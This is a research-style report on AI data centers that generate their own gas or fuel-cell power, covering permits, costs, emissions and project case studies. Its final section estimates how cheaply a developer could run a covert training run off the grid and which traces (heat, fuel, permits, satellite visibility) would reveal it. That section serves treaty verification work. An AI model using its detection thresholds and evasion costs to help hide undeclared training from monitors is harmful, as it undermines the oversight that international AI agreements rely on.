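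Texas permits power plants unusually quickly outside these areas. It reportedly approved a 519 MW engine plant in three weeks under a program that lets applicants pay for overtime and outside reviewers (Hester 2026, *The Great Power Secession*). Texas has no separate siting law for power plants, so the air permit is often the main state approval. The process is fast partly because it leaves out the public. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* describes Texas data centers adding thousands of pollution sources with no public notice or environmental review.

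In the EU, the main permit threshold depends on fuel input, so an engine plant reaches it at about 20 MW of electrical output, no matter how clean its exhaust is.

#### Why fuel cells pass more easily

Fuel cells have no flame, so they produce very little NOx. The 2.45 GW planned for Project Jupiter would emit about 37 tons a year, while engines or turbines with the same total capacity, emitting 0.10 grams per kWh, would produce nearly 2,400 tons. At the fuel cells' rate, a 1.6 GW plant would stay just below even Houston's 25-ton NOx limit.

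On-site power installations need permits. A 73 MW installation for Amazon in Hilliard, Ohio, needed both an air permit and state siting approval, and the city appealed the air permit.

In the earlier calculations, fuel cell power cost $28 per MWh more than engine power over ten years. For 100,000 H100s, that is about $270 million in total, or less than seven weeks of computing at $2.40 per GPU-hour. If the lighter permit saves two months in which the chips would otherwise sit idle, the added computing is worth more than the extra cost of the fuel cells.

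### Effects on gas and power bills

Rissman and Gimon of Energy Innovation, a climate policy group, argued in June 2026 that data centers with on-site gas plants could raise household bills more than grid-connected ones would. Their demand raises the price of gas, which supplies 43 percent of US electricity and sets the power price in most hours. State regulators can make a grid customer pay its full costs, but they can't do this with a data center's private gas contract. The shortage of efficient turbines makes the problem worse.

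The first part of the argument is sound, but the comparison with grid supply is less certain. A grid-connected data center also increases gas use if the utility builds a gas plant to serve it. Analysts expect on-site plants to serve 22 to 32 GW by 2030. If gas supplies 80 percent of that, engines would burn 3.5 to 5.1 billion cubic feet a day at full load, while combined-cycle plants on the grid would burn 2.7 to 3.9 billion. The difference is about 1 billion, or around 1 percent of US production. Much of the price effect therefore comes from the data centers' demand for power rather than from generating it on site, though on-site plants open sooner and so increase gas demand earlier.

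Each 50-cent rise in the gas price would add $3 to $5 per MWh to the wholesale power price in hours when gas plants set it. *Pay Baby Pay*, a report by Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, cites two industry forecasters who expect US gas supply to keep up with demand only if prices rise.

The Institute for Energy Research (2026), a free-market group, found no statistically significant link between a state's concentration of data centers and faster increases in its electricity rates. This finding doesn't rebut Rissman and Gimon's concern about gas prices, because those prices affect many states at once and most of the planned on-site plants haven't opened. Clean Energy Group (2026) shares that concern but acknowledges that private plants can spare other customers the cost of new lines and grid power plants.

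### Emissions compared with the grid

Hausfather, a climate scientist, estimated in October 2026 in the newsletter The Climate Brink that off-grid gas power causes 60 to 80 percent more greenhouse gas emissions than average grid power. Emissions are about 740 kg of CO2-equivalent per MWh for engines and 705 for simple-cycle turbines. Hausfather assumes that 2.3 percent of gas leaks before it reaches the plant and that another 2.8 percent passes through engines unburned. For CO2 alone, the gap is 31 to 63 percent. Fuel cells and on-site combined-cycle plants emit only 7 to 10 percent more than the US grid average.

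The main objection is that the average grid mix doesn't represent the power used to serve a new data center, because the added demand makes some existing plants run more and leads utilities to build others. Rhodium Group modeled how the grid would respond to data center growth by 2035 and found that solar and wind would make up most of the new capacity under favorable conditions, but gas would dominate if it were cheap and clean power were expensive.

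Hausfather's regional results partly address this. Around Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal supplies nearly 60 percent of grid power, on-site engines and turbines emit about as much per unit of electricity as the grid average, but 55 to 64 percent more than a new combined-cycle plant would. So the estimate is fairly accurate if the alternative is a new gas plant on the grid. It would be too high if the grid met the new demand by burning more coal, and too low if it built wind and solar.

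Estimates of total emissions vary because analysts count different plants and assume different running hours. Business Report's *Data centers need power now. Natural gas is filling the gap* cites a BloombergNEF figure of 318 million metric tons of CO2 a year from 99 proposed plants at typical running rates. Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, put the corresponding increase in US power-sector emissions at 20%. Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) gives a higher total of 662 million tons of greenhouse gases from only 74 plants. If that total comes from permit documents, it is calculated as if every machine, including the spares, ran at full output all year.

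## Data centers that built their own power, case by case

On-site gas plants at data centers had about 2 GW of capacity worldwide in March 2026, and developers were planning about 114 GW. The large projects with a public record give mixed evidence on how much of that will open on time. xAI had power in Memphis within months, and OpenAI's off-grid campus in Texas was close to opening 11 months after the engine order. But Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico had neither gas nor an air permit almost a year after its first application. Only Meta's project in Ohio has a reported price per MWh.

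### Planned, ordered and running

The 2 GW and 114 GW figures come from BloombergNEF, which found 115 projects by searching permits, news reports and company announcements. Almost 90 percent of the projects are in the United States, and about 7.5 GW was under construction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

Other totals differ because they count different things. S&P Global and Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* add up the full size of data centers that plan some on-site power, even if the grid will supply part of their electricity. Holbrook and colleagues count equipment that buyers have committed to pay for.

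| Source | What the figure counts | GW |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | Gas generators running at data centers worldwide | 2 |
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | Planned gas generators worldwide | 114 |
| Cleanview | Size of 46 US data centers that plan on-site power | 56 |
| S&P Global, 2026 | Size of 130 North American projects that plan on-site power | 186 |
| S&P Global, 2026 | Data center capacity that on-site plants will serve by 2030 | 22–32 |
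| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | Binding equipment orders | 75 |
| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | US computing capacity running on on-site power by the end of 2026 | About 3 |

The totals also depend on when they were counted. Developers announced about 90 percent of Cleanview's 56 GW in 2025 and placed about 20 GW of the 75 GW of orders in the second quarter of 2026.

Some of the conflict comes from comparing generator capacity with computing capacity. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing. At that ratio, 3 GW of computing needs about 5 GW of generators. That is plausible for the end of 2026, given that 2 GW was running and 7.5 GW was under construction in March.

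At the same ratio, 75 GW of orders would power about 46 GW of computing, well above S&P Global's forecast for 2030. Both figures could be right, because factories will deliver some of the machines after 2030 and some projects will fail. A binding order is better evidence than an announcement that a plant will be built, but buyers have already begun reselling turbines they ordered for failed projects. According to Holbrook and colleagues, other buyers paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them.

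On-site power has spread well beyond xAI. Holbrook and colleagues report that Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Google, previously the most reluctant of the large companies, is installing 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative turbines in Armstrong County, Texas. The number of manufacturers with data center orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22 in a year.

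### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI built the 100,000-GPU cluster at Colossus 1 in four months, a speed that no new grid connection of that size could have matched. It rented most of its first power plant. Solaris Energy Infrastructure supplied 16 MW industrial turbines small enough for ordinary trucks, and VoltaGrid brought 34 truck-mounted systems with piston engines. A company that ordered industrial turbines from the factory would have waited one to three years, according to Pandey and colleagues. By December 2025, xAI had more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centers.

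The plant worked, but the load swings described earlier wore down the turbine shafts until xAI added batteries. As xAI had intended, the plant supplied power until grid power arrived. Some of the turbines were then moved to the next site.

That site, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and its power plant is across the border in Southaven. An xAI affiliate bought the plant's land, a former Duke Energy site, in July 2025. Because the plant is in Mississippi, that state is responsible for its air permit, rather than Shelby County, Tennessee, which had permitted the turbines at Colossus 1.

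Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines as temporary equipment for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026, eight months after xAI bought the land, the state's Permit Board unanimously approved a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 GW.

Relying on the temporary exemption carries a legal risk, because opponents were challenging it in federal court in September 2026. xAI now has a permit for a permanent plant, so a ruling against Mississippi might hurt the next developer who hopes to start the same way more than it hurts xAI.

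xAI has also become a buyer of large turbines. Pandey and colleagues report that it ordered 1.9 GW from South Korea's Doosan Enerbility.

### OpenAI in Abilene and Shackelford County

At Abilene, Texas, on-site generation supplements grid power. Pandey and colleagues list the campus, which OpenAI is developing with Oracle, Crusoe and the energy company Lancium, among the large clusters that run on the grid. A reader comment on Cleanview's analysis quotes a December 2025 Financial Times report that the site would also have ten gas turbines with a capacity of 361 MW.

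The campus is designed for about a gigawatt, so these turbines could power about a third of it. They could help during a shortage or keep the most important computing running in an outage, but they couldn't replace the grid connection. Even this smaller plant needs its own fuel supply, and Crusoe applied by itself to build a 16-inch gas pipeline to the Duroc power plant at Abilene.

The Shackelford County data center has no grid connection for backup. OpenAI and Oracle ordered its 2.3 GW plant in October 2025, the largest order for on-site gas generation at the time. In September 2026, about 11 months after the order, Holbrook and colleagues described the start of operations as imminent. Engines usually take 15 to 24 months to be delivered.

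Using small engines probably shortened the wait. At 4.25 MW each, about 27 engines, including three spares, could supply the first 100 MW of load, so the first buildings can open long before all 500-plus engines are ready. A site with 400 MW turbines can't start in such small steps. VoltaGrid may also have ordered engines before the deal became public, which would make the real wait longer than 11 months.

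A start in the fall of 2026 would therefore be a success for the first phase, but the full 1.4 GW of computing won't have an operating record until later. The campus will also be the first test of whether an off-grid plant this large can keep a gigawatt of computing running through a Texas summer.

### Meta's mixed fleet in Ohio

Meta handled the shortage of machines differently at Socrates South, the 200 MW plant that Williams is building for it in Ohio. The plant combines five types of turbines and engines. Pandey and colleagues infer that Meta and Williams bought whatever they could get on time.

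A mixed fleet is harder to run because the operator needs spare parts and trained staff for five models, but a design fault in one model won't stop the whole plant. The on-site plants let Meta add computing sooner, and they don't have to carry the whole load because the utility AEP still supplies most of the power for Meta's Ohio sites.

This project is the best evidence of what a buyer will pay. The two 200 MW plants in the contract would supply about 3 million MWh a year at a load factor of 0.85, which would cost $420 million to $480 million at the reported $140 to $160 per MWh. The same power would cost about $220 million at the $74 rate in the PJM example.

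Meta would therefore pay $200 million to $260 million more per year than it would for grid power. At 1.4 to 1.5 MW of peak load per megawatt of computing, the extra cost equals 6 to 9 percent of what Meta could earn by renting out the chips at ordinary cloud rates.

### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a $165 billion data center campus that Oracle and the developer BorderPlex Digital Assets are building in Doña Ana County, on the southern edge of New Mexico. It will have 1.3 GW of computing for OpenAI. Its owners chose on-site power to save time, but by November 2026 the campus had buildings that were finished but had no electricity.

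#### From turbines to fuel cells

The developer applied for two air permits on November 17, 2025, one for each of two gas plants. The western plant alone would have had 54 aeroderivative turbines with a combined capacity of about 1,677 MW. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the eastern plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides (NOx) a year, but the developer asked for a cap of 248.90 tons, just below the 250-ton threshold for a full federal review.

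New Mexico's Environment Department decided it couldn't enforce a limit so close to the threshold. The developer lowered both caps to 245 tons, and the department announced that it intended to issue the permits. After the public submitted 7,155 comments, Environment Secretary James Kenney approved a public hearing and moved the decision from April 22 to July 21, Source NM reported.

The developer withdrew both applications on April 27 and replaced the turbines with 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells in a single plant. TechTarget's *Power-hungry AI data centers weigh viable energy sources* adds that the fuel cells also replaced the planned diesel generators. The new plant would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, 92 percent less than the two caps combined.

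The switch to fuel cells probably made the power more expensive. In the earlier calculations, fuel cells cost $30 per MWh more than aeroderivative turbines over ten years. For a site of this size, that is roughly $420 million a year, or what its computing capacity would rent for in 10 to 12 days at cloud prices. The switch would have been well worth the extra cost if it had brought the opening forward by even a few weeks.

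#### The pipeline and the permit

So far it has not. The next table compares the dates for the main steps with what happened.

| Step | Earlier date | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the turbine permits | April 22, 2026 | Moved to July 21; the developer withdrew the applications |
| Gas pipeline in service | August 15, 2026 | Pipeline company's new date is February 1, 2027 |
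| Hearing on the fuel cell permit | October 2026 | Moved to September, then to December 7; the state and the developers asked for another delay |
| Decision on the fuel cell permit | November 23, 2026 | The developer waived the deadline |

The pipeline would have delayed the turbines as well. The state twice refused its proposed route, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). Transwestern, the pipeline company, filed the new date one day before the old one passed. It still needed approval from federal regulators, who had approved none of 33 comparable pipelines as quickly as the February date required. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028.

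In the summer, the developers in the permit case asked for a September hearing because an October date might leave the state too little time to decide by November 23 (KANW, 2026). The New Mexico Supreme Court halted the case on August 23. On September 1 it refused to let even part of the case resume (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*).

The New Mexico Supreme Court unanimously lifted the stay on Project Jupiter's permit on September 17 and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The next hearing was set for December 7. Emissions were still in dispute (Bowling, 2026, *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December*).

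State staff noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations doubled in recent modeling of the fuel cell plant, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The doubling doesn't mean the plant would exceed a limit. But regulators check concentrations in the nearby air as well as the tons emitted each year, so a low annual total isn't enough to show that the plant would comply.

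In early November, Project Jupiter's developers waived the November 23 air permit deadline while regulators sought to postpone the public hearing (Willis, 2026, *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline*). It was the first time the developers had wanted a slower timeline, and the finished buildings still had no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

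The permit could now delay the project even if the gas arrives on time. In October the developers had not started building the power plant, because they were waiting for the state's decision (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

If the chips were ready, each month of delay for the full 1.3 GW would cost $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in lost cloud rents. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the campus would have opened in phases and Oracle can send chips elsewhere.

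### Solar and batteries in Sparks, Nevada

The small data center that Crusoe runs with Redwood Materials in Sparks needs neither a pipeline nor an air permit. It has operated since June 2025, and in March 2026 Crusoe announced an expansion to 20 MW.

Its 99.2 percent availability over seven months means about 41 hours of downtime. At that rate, it would be down for 70 hours a year, compared with about six for the average US grid connection. That much downtime could be acceptable for a training cluster, but not for many customers who rent computing.

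If the site's 12 MW of panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, they can support a steady load of only about 3 MW. The 63 MWh of batteries could carry that load for 21 hours, which is enough for a night but not for several days with little sun. Because the site's grid connection covers such periods, the 99.2 percent figure doesn't measure how reliable the same equipment would be off-grid.

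### The same projects outside the United States

By BloombergNEF's count, the rest of the world has only about a dozen on-site gas projects, and gas prices are one likely reason. In a country where gas cost $15 per MMBtu instead of $4, the Shackelford County campus would spend about $1.4 billion more a year on fuel. The EU's low permit threshold would also make it much harder to start with hundreds of megawatts of temporary machines, as xAI did.

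A developer in Europe or Asia would therefore have more reason to copy the Abilene data center, which pairs a modest gas plant with a grid connection, than the one in Shackelford County.

### How often on-site power was faster

The available dates start from different events, so the times below are only roughly comparable.

| Project | First dated step | Power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Start of the build | Cluster complete | 4 months |
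| Colossus 2 | Land purchase for the plant, July 2025 | Temporary turbines first; permanent permit in March 2026 | 8 months to the permit |
| Shackelford County | Engine order, October 2025 | First phase close to opening in September 2026 | About 11 months |
| Project Jupiter, first power | Permit application, November 2025 | April or May 2027 at the earliest | 17 to 18 months |
| Project Jupiter, full power | Permit application, November 2025 | Mid-2028 | About 31 months |

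The xAI sites and Shackelford County clearly beat the 2.5 to 5 years that Newkirk and colleagues assume for a grid connection. Jupiter might still produce its first power a year before the fastest grid connection would have, but its full supply will take about as long as that connection. Abilene and Meta's Ohio plants can't be compared this way without a public record of their original schedules.

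A few famous projects can't give a reliable success rate, because writers pay most attention to the fastest sites and the most expensive failures. A plant that opens six months late may never make the news. Aggregate figures suggest that delays are common. Holbrook and colleagues see problems for ordered capacity at nearly every stage, from finance to construction labor. Permitting delays also led Nebius to switch from a planned combustion plant in New Jersey to fuel cells.

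Location seems to have affected a project's speed more than the type of generator did. xAI's project was fast because it rented existing machines and Mississippi allowed them to run before it issued a permit. The Shackelford County project, also fast, used small engines in a state that approves power plants quickly and where one agency handles most pipeline approvals. Jupiter was late with turbines and is still late with fuel cells. It needed a new pipeline that both state and federal authorities had to approve, in a place where thousands of people objected to the plant.

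Liberty Energy and PowerBridge plan to have more than 300 MW of generation at their 2 GW campus in West Texas in the fourth quarter of 2027, and the campus may get a grid connection in 2028. If both dates hold, on-site generation will have given the owners power about a year sooner at most.

### What buyers paid for speed

Companies that work on these plants agree that speed comes first. "The market is selecting for speed, not for the cleanest electron," Alex Marshall of Clarke Energy, which sells gas engines, told TechTarget. Cleanview reached a similar conclusion from permits and equipment deals, which showed developers choosing less efficient machines whose power would cost far more. About 75 percent of the equipment it could identify ran on gas, even though many press releases promised renewables. Pandey and colleagues observe that the supplier whose machines are available soonest usually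 wins the order, almost regardless of the machines' specifications.

Most of these observers sell equipment or market data, so their enthusiasm deserves some caution, but the orders and the price Meta reportedly accepted support their view. Companies do not always put speed first, however. In 2024 Amazon canceled plans for gas fuel cells at three data centers in Oregon after the state raised concerns about the cells' carbon emissions.

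The size of the premium is much harder to establish because power contracts are private. Besides Meta's reported price, the best evidence is Oracle's payment to VoltaGrid. If that payment is for Shackelford County, power there costs about $98 to $103 per MWh including fuel, about $40 to $60 less than Meta's.

Part of that gap comes from spare capacity. Meta's 200 MW plant has 1.53 times the capacity it supplies, while the Texas campus has 1.10 to 1.17 times its peak load. In the engine example, that difference adds about $15 per MWh. The rest of the gap could come from Williams's profit, the higher cost of running five kinds of machine, or a Texas price that leaves out some costs.

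Batteries are one such cost. According to Holbrook and colleagues, Liberty Energy's chief financial officer told investors in July 2026 that its data center clients install battery power equal to half their gas capacity on average. For the 280 MW of engines in the earlier example, that would be 140 MW of batteries. Two hours of storage would add roughly $8 to $18 per MWh over ten years, raising the cost of power from $100 per MWh to between $108 and $118.

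## Whether self-powering makes a covert training run more expensive

In a covert training run, a developer trains a large AI model without telling the authorities or other states. Generating the power on site adds little to the cost. For a six-month run on about 76,000 GPUs, it adds 1 to 3 percent compared with a declared run on grid power, and almost nothing compared with a declared run that also generates power on site. The premium becomes large, at about 30 percent, only if the plant serves a single run and then has no further value.

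### Electricity use as a sign of training

If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, each would want to check that the others were complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to do this, including energy monitoring, or looking for power use that suggests a large cluster of GPUs. A government could do some of this monitoring without the other country's permission by studying data from that country's grid. Economists have similarly questioned China's reported growth by comparing it with the country's energy consumption.

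*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for enforcing AI agreements. Five of them include monitoring power consumption to find undeclared data centers, and six include satellite surveillance.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also suggests installing power meters inside declared data centers to check that the reported computing accounts for all the computing the chips performed. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that such a meter can catch, within a day, most training runs disguised as other work, and that the most successful disguise nearly doubled the computing needed. These meters work equally well whether the electricity comes from a utility or from on-site engines.

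On-site power therefore matters mainly in the search for undeclared sites. An off-grid data center has no utility bill, so it doesn't appear in utility records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a weakness of power monitoring at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation may make the practice normal. The US government has moved toward such policies with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

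If leaving the grid were very expensive, the cost alone would discourage some covert projects. The calculations below test whether it is.

### Which declared run to compare it with

The premium depends on how the developer would have powered the same run if it had nothing to hide.

| Power for the declared run | Extra cost of self-powering the covert run |
|---|---|
| Existing grid connection | About $20 to $60 per MWh |
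| Its own gas plant of similar size | Almost none |
| Grid connection that is still years away | Negative, once idle chips are counted |

The $20 to $60 range runs roughly from Curcio's comparison of complete sites to Modo Energy's example of an engine plant.

Most existing data centers use grid power, so the first row is the right baseline for an average declared run in 2026. It is a poor baseline for a new campus in a place like West Texas, where OpenAI and others are openly building off-grid plants, because covert and declared developers there would buy similar engines and burn similar gas.

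The last row is based on the cost of delay. A developer who had already bought 76,000 H100s would lose about $1.6 billion of computing by waiting a year for grid power.

As more declared data centers generate their own power, the extra cost of powering a covert training run compared with a declared one shrinks, even if engines and gas cost as much as before.

### A six-month run on 76,000 GPUs

This example uses a site with a peak load of 100 MW and an average load of 85 MW.

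1. Each H100 needs about 1.3 kW of peak load, including its cooling, so the site can power about 76,000.
2. Six months is 4,380 hours, which gives 333 million GPU-hours. At the rent of $2.40 used earlier, they are worth **$800 million**.
3. The site uses 85 × 4,380 = **372,000 MWh**.
4. A premium of $20 per MWh comes to $7.4 million, or 0.9 percent of the rent. A premium of $60 comes to $22 million, or 2.8 percent.

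Self-powering would add only a small share to the cost of a covert training run because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. At the average US industrial price of $86 per MWh, the run's entire power bill would be $32 million, about 4 percent of the cost of renting the compute. Doubling the price of power would add another $32 million.

The $2.40 rent dates from May 2025. The median rents given earlier for November 2026 were $1.60 for older chips, including the H100, and $5.45 for the newest. The newest chips also use more power, perhaps 3 kW each with cooling, so 100 MW could run only about 33,000 of them.

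| Chips and hourly rent | Rent for the run | $20 premium | $60 premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76,000 H100s at $2.40 | $800 million | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 76,000 H100s at $1.60 | $533 million | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 33,000 of the newest chips at $5.45 | About $800 million | 0.9% | 2.8% |

So the update changes the result only for older chips, and there the premium is still less than 5 percent.

A developer might try to save money by leaving out the spare generators, since a training run can survive interruptions. In the earlier engine example, that lowered the cost of power by $15 per MWh, to the US industrial average. For this run, it would save $5.6 million. That is only 0.7 percent of the rent, so about 31 extra hours of lost computing would cancel the saving.

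The premium would be higher in countries with expensive gas. At $15 per MMBtu, power from engines costs about $194 per MWh, which is $108 above the US industrial average and would add 5 percent to the cost of the run. Gas at $30 would add 11 percent. But grid power in such countries also usually costs more than in the United States, so the true premium would be smaller.

These figures cover only power. A covert project would also have to pay for security, staff, and getting chips outside monitored channels, and it would face penalties if discovered. Any of these could cost more than the power premium, so secrecy could be expensive even if the premium is small.

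### If the plant serves only one run

The ordinary premium is based on spreading the cost of the plant over many years, which a covert project might not be able to do. In the worst case, the plant runs for six months and then has no value.

1. With an overbuild of 1.4, the site needs 140 MW of engines. At $1,850 per kW, they cost $259 million.
2. Fuel and maintenance at $46 per MWh add $17 million.
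3. The site avoids $32 million of grid power at $86 per MWh.

The extra cost is $244 million, or about 30 percent of the rent. That is a premium of more than $650 per MWh, over ten times the top of the ordinary range. If the owner recovers half of the capital by selling or reusing the engines, the extra cost falls to $115 million, or about 14 percent of the rent. Interest at 9 percent for the six months would add about 1.5 percentage points in either case.

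The premium falls quickly if the plant goes on to power other work. The next table includes interest and assumes the engines are worthless at the end of the period. The last column applies the resulting power price to one six-month run.

| Time the plant is in use | Cost of power, $ per MWh | Premium as a share of the run's rent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 772 | 32% |
| 1 year | 425 | 16% |
| 2 years | 244 | 7% |
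| 5 years | 135 | 2% |
| 10 years | 100 | Less than 1% |

A total loss after six months also seems unlikely while generating equipment is scarce, because working used engines should find buyers.

The 30 percent figure is also weak because it counts the full cost of the power plant but only six months' use of the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in mid-2025. At that price, 76,000 chips would cost $2.4 billion. If the project had to write off the chips as well, the power plant would add only about 10 percent to their cost. If it kept the chips for later runs, it could probably keep the plant too.

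The full 30 percent applies only if the chips hold their value and the power plant loses its value, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a typical cost.

### How large training runs are

Laws and proposed agreements usually define a large training run by the number of operations, or individual calculations, that the chips perform. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

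Many of the best models now fall below that threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

The electricity a training run uses can be estimated from its number of operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and real training runs achieve perhaps 30 to 50 percent of that rate.

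1. At 35 percent, 10^26 operations take 79 million GPU-hours.
2. In the 100 MW example, each GPU accounts for 1.12 kW of average load. The run therefore uses roughly **90 GWh**.

By the same method, the six-month run on 76,000 GPUs would reach about 4 × 10^26 operations.

Converting energy use into operations is imprecise. At 30 percent of peak speed, 10^26 operations would take about 104 GWh. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent of peak speed and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, so the run would need only 31 GWh. An inspector who knew that a site had used 90 GWh could conclude only that it had performed between 0.9 × 10^26 and 2.9 × 10^26 operations. Wasil and colleagues likewise warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

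#### The premium for a smaller run

A training run of 10^26 operations spread over six months needs about 18,000 H100s and 24 MW of power at peak. Renting the GPUs at $2.40 per hour each would cost $190 million.

Small power plants cost more per MWh. Judging by Newkirk and colleagues' results for different plant sizes, power for a 24 MW site might cost $35 to $75 per MWh more than for a 131 MW site. Adding this to the ordinary premium over grid power gives $55 to $135 per MWh, or $5 million to $12 million for the run, which is about 3 to 6 percent of the rent.

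That estimate is probably a little high. The model assumes expensive gas and a full set of diesel generators, but a small site could install piston engines, for which having only a few units is less of a disadvantage than it is for turbines. Writing off the whole plant after one run would again add about 30 percent, because the cost of the engines falls in proportion to the value of the computing.

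A developer would gain little secrecy by powering a much smaller run off the grid. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. A run of that size would use about 9 GWh, an average of 2 MW over six months, which doesn't stand out among a utility's ordinary commercial customers.

#### Whether small runs defeat verification

Anthropic's disclosure prompted a debate about how much agreements based on computing power can achieve. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for most such proposals. One of them is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. As backslashN describes the plan, countries could safely publish better training methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster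 large enough to exploit them. That assumption is harder to defend if a cluster of a few tens of thousands of chips is large enough.

In a reply, Vladimir Nesov argues that the answer depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest 2026 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations and that its next one will use about 1.5 × 10^27. On H100s, the next model's training run would take about 1,300 GWh, or an average of 300 MW for six months. Newer chips would use less electricity, but the run would still need a large industrial site. Nesov also estimates that recent improvements in training have cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third, so a project that aimed only to match older models would need far less computing.

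The final training run accounts for only part of the computing power a developer needs. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments and producing training data use a great deal of it. A covert project that did its own research would need electricity for that work as well as for the final run, though it could avoid some of this by relying on published methods.

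### What stays visible off the grid

An off-grid site does not appear in utility records, but it leaves other traces. The next table gives estimates of these for the 100 MW example, using the engine and permit figures from earlier sections.

| Trace | Size in the 100 MW example |
|---|---|
| Equipment | 33 engines of 4.25 MW |
| Fuel | 17 million cubic feet of gas a day |
| Air permit | Potential to emit about 135 tons of nitrogen oxides a year |
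| Heat | About 210 MW, compared with 85 MW at a grid-supplied site |

A data center that powers itself with engines gives off about two and a half times as much heat as one supplied by the grid. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site drawing 85 MW from the grid gives off about 85 MW of heat. An on-site engine plant adds to this because it converts only 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity and releases the rest as heat. The extra heat matters for a covert training run because Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding undeclared sites.

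The fuel supply is also hard to overlook. A supply of that size normally requires a pipeline connection and a contract with a gas company. Delivering the gas by road would take more than 40 trailer loads a day.

Permits are useful evidence in the United States, where a plant that could emit 135 tons a year would exceed the 100-ton threshold for a federal operating permit. They would be weaker evidence for verifying an agreement between rival states, because a government hiding a project would also control its permit records.

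*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) includes off-grid generation in its "power grid analysis." A monitor following this approach would look for generators as well as large utility customers.

#### How much the loss of utility records matters

A steady load of 10 MW in utility records is a reason to look more closely at a site, but it doesn't show that the site trains AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 MW. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137, with a combined capacity of about 10 GW.

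Satellite images can reveal a data center whether it uses grid power or generates its own. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 MW, are still mostly detectable, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Scher and colleagues similarly conclude that sites with more than 100,000 GPUs are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably locate ones with about 10,000. The 76,000-GPU example is well above 10,000, and the 18,000-GPU run is somewhat above it.

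These limits are uncertain. The 10,000 figure is based on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner deliberately tries to hide them.

The research group Epoch AI already maps US data centers from satellite images, building permits and local legal documents, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch had located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It had traced 78 percent of the chips to the companies that own them.

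The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Satellite images of both sites showed activity that didn't match the companies' announcements. Official timelines and permits alone are not enough to track projects, even those that nobody is trying to hide.

#### What monitors could do

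Generator orders will become less informative as on-site power spreads. The 140 MW of engines in the example is about 0.2 percent of the 75 GW that data center developers have on order, so it wouldn't look unusual. Monitors would learn more by matching each large order and each new gas connection to a declared site, then investigating any that don't match. Manufacturers and pipeline companies would have to share their records, which an agreement could require.

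A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, suggests a broader version that links electricity and water records, discharge permits, job advertisements and satellite images in one system. The post describes the idea as very raw, but its structure suits this problem because a site missing from one set of records may still appear in another.

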